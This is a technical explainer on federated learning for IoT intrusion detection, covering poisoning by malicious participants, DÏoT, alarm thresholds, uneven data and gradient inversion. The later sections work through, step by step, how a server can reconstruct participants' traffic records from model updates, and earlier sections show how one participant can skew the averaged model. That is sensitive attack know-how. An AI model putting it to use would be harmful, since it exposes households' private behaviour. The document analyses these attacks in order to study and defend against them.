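# Detecting malicious participants in federated attack detection, and what it costs in privacy and scale

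## How federated learning works and where it trusts its participants

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay where they arise. Each participant trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the result to a central server. The server combines the results into a better model and sends it out, and the cycle repeats. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google coined the term in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016), with mobile phones in mind. What people type on a phone would be excellent training data for a keyboard that predicts the next word, but few people would want to upload it. According to *The UK-US Blog Series on Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning*, an introduction from the US standards institute NIST, Google and Apple have since used the method in products such as Google's Gboard keyboard and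 Apple's speech recognition.

Manufacturers often rush smart home devices, such as cameras and plugs, to market with easily guessed passwords. Malware such as Mirai exploits this to spread. It infects a device, scans for other vulnerable ones and floods targets with traffic on command. The devices have too little memory and power to run their own defences, but everything they send passes through the gateway that connects the home to the internet. A smart plug's normal traffic is repetitive, so a model on the gateway can learn the pattern and raise an alarm when the plug starts scanning unfamiliar addresses.

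A smart plug sends very little traffic to learn from. In *DÏoT*, Nguyen, Marchal and colleagues (2018) built a detector of this kind and tested how much traffic it needed. For two models of smart plug, the false alarms stopped after somewhat less than 25 hours of recorded traffic. The researchers put the need at 2.5 hours each for ten gateways sharing the work, apparently by dividing by ten. A day is a short wait, so the stronger case for pooling is coverage. A detector flags legitimate behaviour it has never seen, and one household may take months to show everything a device can do. When the researchers gave each gateway only a small random slice of the data, the share of harmless traffic that the shared model wrongly flagged fell by 21 percentage points, to zero, as the number of gateways grew to 15.

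The gateways could pool their raw traffic instead, but a log of when the kettle boils and the camera switches on is close to a diary of the household. Federated learning lets them pool what they have learned from it. (The results they send can still leak some of the data behind them, and the European Union (2025) warns in a briefing on the technique against assuming that they are anonymous.)

### One round, worked by hand

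At the start of a round the server picks some or all of the participants and sends each one the current model, that is, the long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, that training adjusts. Each participant makes several passes over its own data, changing the weights a little after every small batch so that the model's errors shrink. It then sends the server its update, either the new weights or the change in them, together with the number of samples it trained on. The server averages the new weights in proportion to the sample counts:

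w = Σₖ (nₖ / n) · wₖ

Here wₖ stands for participant k's weights, nₖ for its sample count, and n for the round's total sample count. McMahan and colleagues named the procedure federated averaging, and DÏoT uses the same formula.

Averaging two trained networks does not always give a useful model. McMahan and colleagues trained two small networks to read handwritten digits, each on its own 600 images. When the networks started from different random weights, their average was a bad model. When they started from the same weights, the average did better on the full training set than either network alone. Federated averaging starts every round from a shared model, as in the second case. It also needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds than the standard alternative, in which participants report after every step. The reduction comes mostly from extra computation by the participants, which the server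 does not observe.

Take a single parameter and three gateways.

| Gateway | Samples | Share of total | Value sent | Share × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| B | 300 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.12 |
| C | 600 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| Sum | 1,000 | 1.0 | | **0.44** |

The new value is 0.44. If gateway A sends −5 instead of 0.2, its term becomes 0.1 × (−5) = −0.5, and the average drops to −0.08. A participant with a tenth of the data has flipped the sign of the parameter, although the other two sent 0.4 and 0.5. A person would notice that −5 is far from the other two values, but the formula has no step that checks for this. A real model requires this sum for every parameter, and even the simple digit-reading network had 199,210.

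Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved the general case in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*. If the server multiplies each contribution by a fixed non-zero number and adds the results, anyone who controls a single contributor can make the total any value they choose. In the example, gateway A could set the parameter to exactly zero by sending −4.2. The proof assumes the attacker knows everything the others send, but a rough guess is enough to do damage. The paper considers machines in a data centre, which send the direction of the next adjustment instead of finished weights. The proof depends only on the addition, so it also applies to federated averaging. "Byzantine", in the title and in much of this literature, is a distributed computing term for a machine that may behave in any way, through a fault or malice.

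The server also trusts the sample counts that participants report. If gateway A honestly sends 0.2 but reports 9,000 samples when it has 100, the average falls from 0.44 to 0.22. If it sends −5 with the same false count, the average falls to −4.50. Shi, Wan and colleagues (2021) point out in *Challenges and Approaches for Mitigating Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* that the server has no effective way to check the size or quality of anyone's data, because the purpose of federated learning is to keep that data out of its reach.

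A false count can also defeat rules that are meant to resist extreme values. The plain median of −5, 0.4 and 0.5 is 0.4, the same as before the attack. A median that weights each value by its declared samples returns −5, because gateway A now claims nine tenths of the total. Portnoy, Tirosh and Hendler (2020), in *Towards Federated Learning With Byzantine-Robust Client Weighting*, found the same problem in training, where a single participant that declared ten million samples degraded the mean, the median and the trimmed mean (an average that first drops the highest and lowest values). They cap the declared counts so that the tenth of participants with the largest counts can never hold more than half of the total weight. Without attackers, the capped version was about as accurate as the version with full weights. Ignoring the counts altogether reduced accuracy.

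McMahan and colleagues, who proposed the original method, knew that some participants might "never respond or send corrupted updates", but left this aside as a practical matter. They also considered it a privacy advantage that the server doesn't need to know who sent each update, so updates can be sent without identifying information. This makes it harder to find the participant behind a bad update.

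### Who takes part, and how much they differ

How hard it is to find malicious participants depends a good deal on who the participants are. The survey *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two settings. In the cross-device setting, the participants are up to ten billion phones or small connected devices. The server typically selects between 50 and 5,000 for a round, and 5% or more of those drop out before they finish. A device will probably take part only once in training a given model, and the server has no lasting identifier for it. In the cross-silo setting, the participants are organisations such as banks or hospitals, usually between 2 and 100. They are nearly always available, the server can address each one by name, and each can take part in every round.

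For a defender, the difference in identity matters more than the difference in size. A server that works with the same thirty organisations every round can keep a record of each and detect when one starts to drift, but it has only a single update by which to judge a participant that appears once. Home gateways fall in between. There may be as many of them as there are phones, but they have mains power, stay online and belong to a known customer, so an operator could in principle follow each one over time. Busnel and Lavaur's tutorial, *Federated Learning and Network Security*, places most collaborative systems nearer the cross-silo end, with several organisations each monitoring its own network. When NIST surveyed practical uses of federated learning, the successful ones it listed were consumer products, and it found few cases of separate organisations training a model together.

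In either setting, the participants' data differ in kind (called non-IID, short for "not independent and identically distributed"), in amount (called unbalanced), or in both. For example, one house has four cameras and another only smart plugs, and one company's traffic is mostly email while another runs a factory floor. Busnel and Lavaur add that organisations also differ in their security products and sometimes in the design of their models. Because of these differences, even honest participants send updates that differ from one another.

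Differences in the amount of data alone have this effect. *A Huber Loss Minimization Approach to Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* (2023) estimates that the typical distance between an honest participant's update and the true direction shrinks with the square root of its sample count. Gateway A's update, from 100 samples, will on average be about 2.4 times (the square root of six) as far from the true direction as gateway C's, from 600. A distant update is good evidence of malice if the participant has plenty of data, but may be due to chance if it has little. Differences in the kind of data make things worse. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues, 2026) still identifies them as the reason malicious participants are especially hard to withstand.

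### Hostile owners and hijacked nodes

A malicious participant sends an update that is harmful by design. The owner may have joined the training to corrupt it, and can freely change the software on the gateway. Or an outsider may have hijacked an innocent owner's node, or a device behind it.

In *DÏoT*, Nguyen and colleagues assumed that the gateway is not compromised, as one assumes of a firewall, and suggested that special hardware could let a remote party verify its software. They conceded that the assumption is weak against a hostile owner, who has physical access to the gateway and can tamper with it. Two years later, several of the same researchers showed that an attacker can poison the training without touching the gateway. In the attack that Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues (2020) describe in *Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning-based IoT Intrusion Detection System*, an infected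 camera or plug mixes small amounts of malicious traffic into its normal traffic. The gateway collects the mixture as training data and sends out a harmful update, even though its software is intact and would pass verification. For training purposes, the household is then a malicious participant without its residents knowing.

### Measuring hits and false alarms

An alarm's true positive rate is the share of real attacks that set it off, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless events that set it off. One rate means little without the other, because an alarm that always goes off catches every attack and one that never goes off has no false positives.

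The false positive rate needs particular care, because harmless events are so common. DÏoT examines traffic in windows of 250 packets. With a separate model for each type of device it caught 95.6% of attack windows and raised no false alarm in a week of normal use with 14 devices. With one model for all types it caught more, 97.21%, at a false positive rate of 0.67%. That sounds negligible. But the 14 devices produced about 9,150 windows in the week, and 0.67% of those is 61 false alarms, or between eight and nine a day. Few households would put up with that for long. (Nguyen and colleagues warn of hundreds a day in a home with dozens of devices, which is too gloomy on their own figures: the same rate gives perhaps thirty.)

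The same two rates apply to a test for malicious participants, counted over participants instead of windows of traffic. If a round has 1,000 participants, ten of them malicious, a test with a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 1% will flag nine or ten malicious participants and about ten honest ones. Only about half of the participants it flags are therefore malicious.

### Two jobs with one name

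Security researchers use "anomaly detection" for two different jobs, and papers on federated attack detection often need both. The attacker that Nguyen and colleagues describe has to get past both kinds, one on the gateway and the other on the server.

The attack detector runs continuously on the gateway and looks for attacks by comparing the packets a device sends with the normal behaviour of that type of device. It is the model that the participants train together. The participant check looks for bad contributors to that training, usually on the server once a round, by comparing participants' updates with one another or with some reference. A false alarm from the attack detector may disconnect a household device such as a kettle, while one from the participant check excludes an honest household, perhaps one with unusual devices, from the training.

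Missing a malicious participant can do more harm than missing an infection. A missed infection leaves an infected device in one home, but when the participant check misses a malicious participant, the server includes the bad update in the shared model and sends the result to every home. Corrupting the shared model like this is called poisoning. The most difficult form to deal with is the backdoor, in which the model works normally except on inputs the attacker has chosen. A detector with a backdoor for one kind of malware would still pass a test on ordinary traffic and on every other attack. Busnel and Lavaur also mention that attackers might poison a detector so that it sends its operators too many alerts, until they stop reading them.

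Each gateway leaves traffic that the current detector flags out of its training data, so the detector filters what the next model learns. If an infected device's traffic passes the filter, the next model learns to treat such traffic as normal, and the server spreads that error to gateways that have never had an infected device behind them. Nguyen and colleagues assumed that devices are clean when they leave the factory, which protects the first round of training but not the retraining that follows. If a gateway's owner is hostile, the filter offers no protection because the owner controls the gateway it runs on, and only the server can catch the bad update.

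## Building an attack detector from many edge nodes

Anyone building a shared attack detector has to decide where to monitor, what the detector should learn, whether one model can serve every kind of device, and how unusual traffic must be to trigger an alarm. The most striking failure in the studies below came from an alarm threshold that nobody had adjusted.

### Where to monitor and what to learn

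A detector can run on the device itself. In *Federated Learning and LLM-Driven Threat Intelligence for Zero Trust IoT Architecture* (2026), every node trains on its own traffic and sends the server only model parameters. This requires spare computing power, which cameras and plugs lack, so Nguyen and colleagues put DÏoT's detector on the gateway. This placement is also more secure, because malware that takes over a camera can switch off a detector running there but would have to break into the gateway to switch off one running on it. However, a gateway or router can monitor only the traffic that reaches it. Some useful measurements, such as how long a message took to travel its whole route, are available only further up the network.

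An attack detector can learn either what attacks look like or what normal behaviour looks like. The first kind is a classifier trained on traffic labelled as harmless or malicious, and it tends to do well on the attacks it was trained on. But few households can supply labelled attacks, and in federated learning the shortage is uneven, since one participant may have suffered several kinds of attack and another none. The second kind learns only from normal traffic, which every participant has, and flags departures from it. It needs no labels and can in principle catch an attack that nobody has seen before, but it raises false alarms when someone develops a new but harmless habit.

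*Fed-DTCN*, a 2026 paper, compares a detector that learns without attack labels with a classifier on attacks that were absent from training. The label-free detector kept its F1 score above 95% even when participants held very different amounts of data, while the classifier failed badly. The F1 score combines precision (the share of alarms that are real) with recall (the true positive rate) and is high only when both are. The label-free detector's developers ran the comparison, so the gap may be smaller than reported, but its direction is what one would expect.

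A single model for all devices is simpler to run and has more training data, but Nguyen and colleagues gave each device type its own model. They reasoned that a smart plug has only a few functions, which a model trained only on smart plugs can describe tightly. Their single model raised false alarms daily in homes where the separate models raised none, which supports this reasoning. Separate models also have drawbacks that the experiment did not measure. The gateway must know the type of every device, and if few households own a device, its model has few contributors, each with a large share in the average.

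### DÏoT, packet by packet

Nguyen and colleagues describe DÏoT as the first system to use federated learning for this kind of detection. It treats a device's traffic as a language and learns which "words" normally follow which. The gateway begins by reducing each packet to seven properties, which it takes from the packet's header without looking at the contents:

- the direction, in or out;
- the type of port at the device's end (a port is a number that tells a machine which program a packet is for, and DÏoT distinguishes system, user and dynamic ports);
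- the type of port at the remote end;
- the length, with a bin for each of the device type's eight commonest lengths and a ninth for all others;
- the TCP flags, which mark the steps of opening, using and closing a connection;
- the protocols the packet uses;
- the time since the previous packet, in three bins.

Each combination of the seven that occurs for a device type becomes one symbol. The properties reflect how attacks behave. A device flooding a victim sends packets and gets few replies, for example, and one common flood consists of nothing but requests to open a connection. (The time bins may contribute little. They separate gaps below 0.001 milliseconds, from there to 0.05, and above 0.05, but even Mirai's floods averaged one packet every 0.7 milliseconds, which falls in the slowest bin unless the packets came in bursts.)

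Counting symbols would not be enough. In recordings of an Edimax smart plug, some harmless packets and some of Mirai's turned into the same symbols. The order of the symbols separates them better, so DÏoT uses a recurrent neural network, a type of model that reads a sequence item by item and carries a memory forward. For each packet the network estimates how probable its symbol is, given the 20 symbols before it:

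pᵢ = P(sᵢ | sᵢ₋₂₀, …, sᵢ₋₁)

DÏoT classifies a packet as anomalous if pᵢ is below 0.01. In one stretch of the plug's traffic, two malware packets received probabilities below 0.0001, and the harmless packet immediately after them received one below 0.000001 because that sequence was new to the network. An alarm for every anomalous packet would be useless, since one odd packet can make the harmless packets near it look anomalous and ordinary traffic is also noisy.

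DÏoT instead looks at windows of 250 packets and raises an alarm when more than half of a window is anomalous. This condition removes a great deal of noise. If every harmless packet had a 5% chance of looking anomalous, a window would contain 12 or 13 such packets on average, and the alarm needs 126. (The chances are not independent, as the plug shows, so bursts of false anomalies can still occur.)

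Each gateway trains the models for the types of device connected to it, and the server averages the results, weighted by sample count, as in the earlier worked example. In the experiments, each gateway made 17 passes over its data per round, for three rounds.

### What DÏoT caught

Nguyen and colleagues recorded 33 consumer devices, which their software grouped into 23 types, and infected the five vulnerable ones with Mirai. Detection varied with what the malware was doing.

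| What Mirai was doing | Packets per second | Attack windows detected | Average time to detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting for commands | 0.05 | 33.33% | 68 minutes |
| Preparing a device for infection | 426.66 | 100% | 0.52 seconds |
| Uploading itself | 721.18 | 93.45% | 0.27 seconds |
| Scanning for other devices | 752.60 | 100% | 0.17 seconds |
| Flooding a target | 1,412.94 | 88.96% | 0.09 seconds |

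DÏoT's 95.6% detection rate is the average of the four active stages and leaves out the waiting stage. In that stage, an infected device sends one packet every 20 seconds, so it needs well over an hour to fill a window, and DÏoT misses two windows in three. For the active stages, the percentages understate how well DÏoT performs. A flood fills more than five windows a second, so a detector that catches 89% of them will raise an alarm almost immediately. DÏoT needed only 223 packets to detect the preparation stage, which takes Mirai more than 900 packets, so a gateway could block the attack before the malware arrives.

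The evidence for detection is limited because the researchers chose their two thresholds, 0.01 and one half, partly by looking at the same Mirai recordings they then used to report detection. All the attacks also came from one malware family on three device types. The absence of false alarms during a week in real homes is more convincing, since they set the thresholds using other recordings of harmless traffic.

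Splitting the training data slightly reduced detection. A model trained centrally caught 95.60% of attack windows, compared with 95.43% when the same data was divided among five participants, 95.01% among nine and 94.07% among 15. There were no false alarms in any of the four cases. But all the data came from one set of recordings of the same 14 devices. Real households differ from one another far more than these participants did, so the experiment provides little evidence of how well detection would work across them.

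Besides clean devices and an uncompromised gateway, DÏoT assumes that the gateway can identify each device's type. It uses an existing tool for this, which needs 30 minutes of traffic and is right 98.2% of the time. If the gateway misidentifies a device, it compares that device with the wrong model.

A manufacturer's software update can change a device's behaviour overnight and set off alarms in thousands of homes. Nguyen and colleagues propose that the server treat a sudden wave of alarms for one device type as a sign of an update, cancel the alarms and retrain the model. But a fast-spreading infection produces the same wave, and retraining on it would make every gateway treat the infection as normal. The researchers therefore suggest that a human expert confirm each cancellation, which they expect to be rare. This confirmation is probably the last step in DÏoT that an operator should automate.

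### An autoencoder on Raspberry Pis

Most detectors of this kind since DÏoT use an autoencoder. This is a neural network that squeezes its input through a narrow middle layer and then tries to rebuild the input from what is left. After training on normal traffic it rebuilds normal traffic well and unfamiliar traffic badly, so the reconstruction error can serve as an alarm signal:

E = ‖x − x̂‖²

Here x is the list of measurements and x̂ is the rebuilt list. Suppose the measurements are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1, and the network returns 0.2, 0.4 and 0.1. The error is 0.1² = 0.01. Now suppose an attack raises the first measurement to 0.9. The network was trained only on small values for that measurement, and it returns 0.3, 0.5 and 0.1. The error is then 0.6² = 0.36.

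Chaudhary, Rajasegarar and colleagues (2026) tried this on real hardware in *In-network Attack Detection with Federated Deep Learning in IoT Networks*. They used nine Raspberry Pi single-board computers with ZigBee radios, which are common in home automation. Four acted as sensors, three as routers, one as the coordinator and one as the attacker. Only the three routers trained the model, an autoencoder that takes 31 measurements for each one-minute window, including average delays, how irregular the delays are, message counts for each pair of nodes, and the number of hops. The coordinator can compute all 31, but the routers, which are closer to the edge, can compute only some of them and fill in the rest with zeros.

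The routers trained on five hours of normal traffic. The researchers then carried out 24 redirection attacks, in which the attacker tells a node to send its messages to the wrong place. They set each router's alarm threshold k standard deviations above the mean reconstruction error on an hour of normal traffic. They tried k from 1 to 4 and kept the value with the best F1 score. For comparison, they trained a central model on data collected at the coordinator.

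| Router | Training | Best k | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | Federated | 4 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| R1 | Central | 4 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| R2 | Federated | 1 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| R2 | Central | 4 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| R3 | Federated | 2 | 0.29 | 0.87 | 0.44 |
| R3 | Central | 4 | 0.42 | 0.96 | 0.59 |

Chaudhary and colleagues conclude that federated training does nearly as well as central training. That is true on R1, and on R2 federated training did better. On R3 it did clearly worse, and neither version is usable there. The reported rates imply that the federated detector flagged about one in five normal windows on R3, or some 280 false alarms a day at one window a minute. Even on R1, the best case, it would raise about 22 a day.

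The choice of k also inflates the results in every row, because the researchers picked the value that worked best against the attacks. An operator using an autoencoder because they have only normal traffic could not do this and would have to guess.

### Setting the alarm threshold

The testbed's figures also show that the threshold has to be set separately for each model and router. On R1, the federated model's average error on normal traffic was about 0.026, well above the central model's best threshold of 0.0039. An operator who switched to the federated model but kept the old threshold would get an alarm for practically every window. R1's best threshold for the federated model, 0.0603, is about 17 standard deviations above R3's normal error, so on R3 it would miss all but the most blatant attacks.

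A common alternative to counting standard deviations is to use a percentile. *Federated Learning and LLM-Driven Threat Intelligence for Zero Trust IoT Architecture* uses the 95th percentile of the error on normal traffic, so 5% of normal traffic lies above the threshold by construction. In DÏoT's test homes, with about 9,150 windows a week, a 5% rate would mean 65 false alarms a day. The zero-trust system passes whatever it flags to a language model for a closer look, so its false alarms use computing time rather than a resident's attention. *Energy-Efficient Hierarchical Federated Anomaly Detection for the Internet of Underwater Things* (2026) uses the 99th percentile, which would still mean 13 false alarms a day in the same homes.

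An autoencoder rebuilds its training data better than new data, so a percentile threshold taken from training errors, as in *GCA* (2026), will tend to be too low. The underwater system instead takes its threshold from a stretch of normal data set aside for the purpose. Taking the percentile from the traffic being inspected is worse, because it flags the same share of traffic however many attacks there are. In one example from *Collaborative Zone-Adaptive Zero-Day Intrusion Detection for IoBT* (2026), a paper on military sensor networks, the 95th percentile flagged 18,735 of 374,695 samples, exactly the top 5%. If a fifth of the samples had been attacks, the rule would have missed at least three quarters of them. The paper proposes using a clustering algorithm to sort the errors into a low group and a high group, then putting the threshold between them. This adapts to the amount of attack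 traffic, but it still splits the errors into two groups, and so flags some traffic, when there are no attacks.

A federation also has to choose between one threshold for all participants and a separate one for each. *GCA* gives each participant its own. The underwater paper recommends separate thresholds when participants' data differ strongly, but uses a single one for simplicity.

### How uneven data break a detector that looks sound

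Robalino-Díaz, Cabrera-Andrade and colleagues (2026), in *Structural impact of non-IID heterogeneity on federated behavioral anomaly detection*, show that a single threshold can fail badly. They divided labelled traffic among ten participants, eight with data from household and industrial devices and two with records from medical devices. They trained a simple classifier twice, once centrally and once by federated averaging over 20 rounds. The classifier gave each stretch of activity a probability of being an attack, and in both cases a probability above 0.5 counted as an alarm.

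| | Central | Federated |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| Recall | 0.993 | 0.530 |
| Precision | 0.969 | 0.998 |
| Attacks missed | 101 | 7,246 |
| False alarms | 484 | 14 |

The ROC curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless sample. The area therefore measures how well a detector ranks samples, and it does not depend on the alarm threshold.

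Suppose a central model gives three attacks the scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and two harmless samples 0.3 and 0.2. A federated model gives the same attacks 0.6, 0.4 and 0.35, and the harmless samples 0.1 and 0.05. Both models rank every attack above every harmless sample, so both have an area under the curve of 1. With the threshold at 0.5, the central model catches all three attacks and the federated model catches one. With a threshold of 0.2, the federated model would catch all three.

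Something similar happened in the experiment, mostly to the medical participants. About 95% of their samples were anomalous, compared with a little under half of the other participants' samples. Recall fell to 0.290 on the medical data but was still 0.917 on the rest. Averaging combined weights that had been fitted to very different proportions of attacks, and the scores of most medical attacks fell below 0.5. The typical gap between the predicted probability and the real frequency of attacks grew from 1.4 to 65.7 percentage points on the medical data.

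Robalino-Díaz and colleagues tested one remedy, Platt scaling. It passes each score through an S-shaped curve with two parameters, fitted on labelled examples so that the outputs match real frequencies. This changes the scores but keeps their ranking, so it has the same effect as moving the threshold. Overall recall rose from 0.530 to 0.999, and medical recall from 0.290 to 0.990.

The medical result is much weaker than it looks. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of attacks caught and the share of harmless samples correctly left unflagged, fell from 0.645 to 0.607. With recall at 0.990, this means the detector raised false alarms on about 78% of harmless medical samples. When 95% of samples are anomalous, a detector that flags nearly everything has excellent recall and precision. The area under the curve was 0.940 for the medical data alone, compared with 0.995 overall, so the detector's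 ranking of medical samples was weaker to begin with and no threshold could have fully fixed it. The wrong threshold explains most of the missed attacks, but correcting it does not give the medical participants a good detector.

Recall also depended on when training stopped. It stayed above 0.99 for the first four rounds, dropped to 0.775 in round 6, recovered to 0.980 in round 12, fell to 0.373 in round 19 and ended at 0.530 in round 20. An operator who released the new model after every round would have protected the medical devices well in some rounds and poorly in others. Testing each model before release on held-out data from each group of participants would have revealed the drops with little extra work.

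The study is better evidence for the mechanism than for the exact figures. Its inputs include the proportion of anomalous events in each stretch of activity, which a deployed detector would not know, and this probably inflates the ranking scores. Some of its counts are also inconsistent, with one participant having 113 samples in the data description but 3,049 in the test set. A network in which 95% of activity is anomalous is also unusual. Still, the mechanism requires only that participants have different proportions of attacks, as real participants do.

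### Federated methods compared on attack traffic

Researchers have proposed many changes to federated averaging to cope with uneven data. In *Federated Learning in the Wild*, Doriguzzi-Corin, Sabel and colleagues (2025) compared seven methods on denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target until it stops responding. They gave each of 13 participants harmless traffic and one type of attack that no other participant had, in differing amounts. The shared model then had to recognise all 13 types. The table gives F1 scores for the two hardest attacks, a flood of web requests and a flood of requests to open a connection (a SYN flood), and the mean over all 13.

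| Method | What it changes | Web flood | SYN flood | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | nothing: plain federated averaging | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.897 |
| FedProx | penalises local models that stray from the shared one | 0.00 | 0.28 | 0.815 |
| SCAFFOLD | corrects each participant's training for its drift | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.893 |
| FedALA | blends the shared model with the participant's previous one | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.814 |
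| DAFL | leaves out participants with low local accuracy | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.855 |
| FedSBS | favours participants likely to improve the model | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.877 |
| FLAD | gives more training to participants the shared model serves badly | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.984 |

Six of the seven methods missed the web flood altogether, and the mean hides it. A detector with a score of 0.897 sounds respectable, but the participant that suffers web floods would have no protection from it. That participant also had the least data, so averaging by sample count gave its update almost no weight. Its attack was unusual too, since apart from the SYN flood all the others use a different transport protocol. DAFL made matters worse by design. It excludes any participant whose local accuracy is below 60%, and the one with the web floods was consistently below. (A participant check that looks for updates unlike the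 rest risks the same mistake.)

FLAD succeeded because in every round each participant reports how accurate the shared model is on its own data, and the server assigns more training where accuracy is low. The participant with the web floods trained in 68% of rounds, compared with an average of 39%. FLAD also took the longest to train, and it averages updates without regard to sample counts. Doriguzzi-Corin co-wrote the original FLAD paper with one other person, and the other methods ran for as many rounds as FLAD needed, so independent confirmation would be useful. The scores of 0.00 leave little doubt that the other six methods failed, at least in this setting. FLAD's design has a weakness for defenders because the server cannot check the accuracy that a participant reports.

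Robalino-Díaz and colleagues recommended FedProx but did not test it. They expected it to damp the swings between rounds because it penalizes local models for moving far from the shared one. In the comparison by Doriguzzi-Corin and colleagues, FedProx did worse than plain averaging, because the penalty that steadies training also keeps a participant with a rare attack from learning to detect it. The comparison included only one penalty strength, so a weaker penalty might have done better.

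Another approach is to share only part of the model. In *F-ACVAE* (Ansarimehr, Changiz and colleagues, 2026), each participant keeps the half of the autoencoder that compresses its traffic, so each device can represent its traffic differently. The server averages only the half that rebuilds the traffic, together with a few smaller parts. It also limits how far any participant can move a parameter in one round, and changes the shared model slowly. On N-BaIoT, a public dataset of nine devices infected with Mirai and a similar malware family, Bashlite, *F-ACVAE* reached an average accuracy of 99.0%, against 95.2% for the best centrally trained competitor. *FedP3E* (2025), in which participants exchange compact summaries of each class of traffic as well as model weights, reports 99.57% on the same dataset with mildly uneven data and 95.11% with severely uneven data, better than FedAvg and FedProx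 in both cases.

About 92% of the samples in N-BaIoT are malicious, so a detector that called everything an attack would be about 92% accurate on the full dataset. By that standard, 95.11% is a modest result and 99% a good one. Ansarimehr and colleagues also report a 99.0% F1 score averaged over all classes, which corrects for the imbalance. But the central competitor was a different model, so its lower score does not show that federated training beats central training. Their method also needs labelled attacks, and they tested it on the same kinds of attack it had trained on. The results therefore measure how well the detector recognises Mirai and Bashlite, not how it would respond to new attacks.

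Ansarimehr and colleagues argue that keeping half of the model on the device gives strong protection against attempts to reconstruct the training data from the updates. They did not test this by attacking their own system, and they leave defences against some such attacks to future work.

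## Checking what model updates reveal, and hiding them

Ansarimehr and colleagues relied on a privacy benefit they had not tested, which is not unusual. Advocates of federated learning often claim that raw data stay on the node, that updates reveal nothing about those data, and that updates are therefore anonymous. An operator should check each claim separately before promising it to customers.

Keeping raw data on the node protects less than it seems to, because the gateway still collects the household's traffic and anyone who breaks into it can read that traffic. In the EU briefing mentioned earlier, *Tech Dispatch Federated Learning* (2025), the Spanish data protection agency (AEPD) and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) point out that federated learning does not change how much personal data a device uses for training. They recommend encrypting the data stored on the device.

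Model updates can reveal information about the data used to compute them, and device traffic is sensitive because it reflects what people do at home. A camera that uploads a burst of large packets at ten past six every weekday has probably recorded somebody coming home. Two weeks without traffic from the kettle suggest a holiday, and the mere presence of a connected blood pressure monitor suggests something about a resident's health. An observer can infer all this from the times, sizes and addresses of packets, without their contents. In a close parallel, *TS-Inverse* (2025) shows that a server can reconstruct a household's series of electricity readings from the updates of a model that forecasts demand, without interfering in the training.

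Recovered traffic is also useful to an attacker who has no interest in the residents. In *FedDef*, a study of federated intrusion detection, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2022) point out that recovered records show what normal traffic looks like in a particular network. They used such records to generate malicious traffic that got past detectors.

### Reading a record off an update

The simplest leak needs no more than division. Take one neuron in the first layer of a detector. It multiplies each measurement by a weight, adds the results and adds one more number, the bias:

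z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + b

Training computes the gradient, which measures how the model's error L responds to a small change in each parameter. Call the error's response to z itself c. A small change in w₁ changes z by x₁ times as much, and a small change in b changes z by exactly as much, so

∂L/∂w₁ = c · x₁ and ∂L/∂b = c

Dividing one by the other gives x₁, whatever c was.

Suppose the measurements are the 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1 of the earlier autoencoder example, and c is 0.4. The weight gradients are then 0.08, 0.20 and 0.04, and the bias gradient is 0.4. Dividing each weight gradient by the bias gradient gives back the original measurement. This also works if the gateway sends new weights instead of gradients, because the server can subtract the weights it sent out, and the size of the training step cancels in the division. Leaving out the bias hides little, because the weight gradients are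 still in the same proportions as the measurements.

Attacks like this one, which work backwards from an update to the data, are called gradient inversion. When no simple formula gives the data, the attacker can start with an invented record, compute the update it would produce, and adjust the record until that update matches the real one. Chen and colleagues did this with KDD99, an old public dataset of network connections. The table shows part of one original record and the attacker's reconstruction of it.

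| | Original | Recovered, no protection | Recovered, noise added to the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration (scaled 0 to 1) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| Protocol code | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Service code | 12 | 12 | 1 |
| Bytes sent (scaled 0 to 1) | 0.0002 | 0.0005 | 0.00 |

Without protection, the attacker recovered the protocol and service exactly and closely approximated the rest. The attacker knew the model, the batch size and the range of each measurement, as a server normally would.

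### Larger batches and more training steps

Participants rarely train on one record at a time, and simple division doesn't recover the individual records in a larger batch. Suppose the batch also contains a window with the measurements 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, for which c is 0.1. The weight gradients add up to 0.14, 0.21 and 0.07, and the bias gradient to 0.5. Division gives 0.28, 0.42 and 0.14, a blend that matches neither window. Chen and colleagues prove that their version of the formula works only for a batch of one.

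Many networks, however, use ReLU neurons, which output zero whenever z is negative. A record that leaves such a neuron at zero adds nothing to that neuron's gradient. In a layer with hundreds of neurons, a few will usually respond to just one record in the batch, and for those neurons the division is exact again.

*Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) builds on this. Once the server has recovered one record, it can use its own copy of the model to calculate that record's contribution to every other neuron's gradients and subtract it. In the example, subtracting the first window's share leaves weight gradients of 0.06, 0.01 and 0.03 and a bias gradient of 0.1. Dividing the weight gradients by the bias gradient now gives 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, which is the second window. Each record recovered this way can expose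 others.

They tested this on a small network with 1,000 neurons in its first layer. One dataset contained smartphone motion recordings with 561 measurements each, which are closer to device traffic than photographs are. A server that only observed the updates could recover all records from a batch of 64, 48% from a batch of 128 and 12% from a batch of 256. A dishonest server that altered the model before sending it out, and had one batch of similar data, could recover every record from batches of up to 512.

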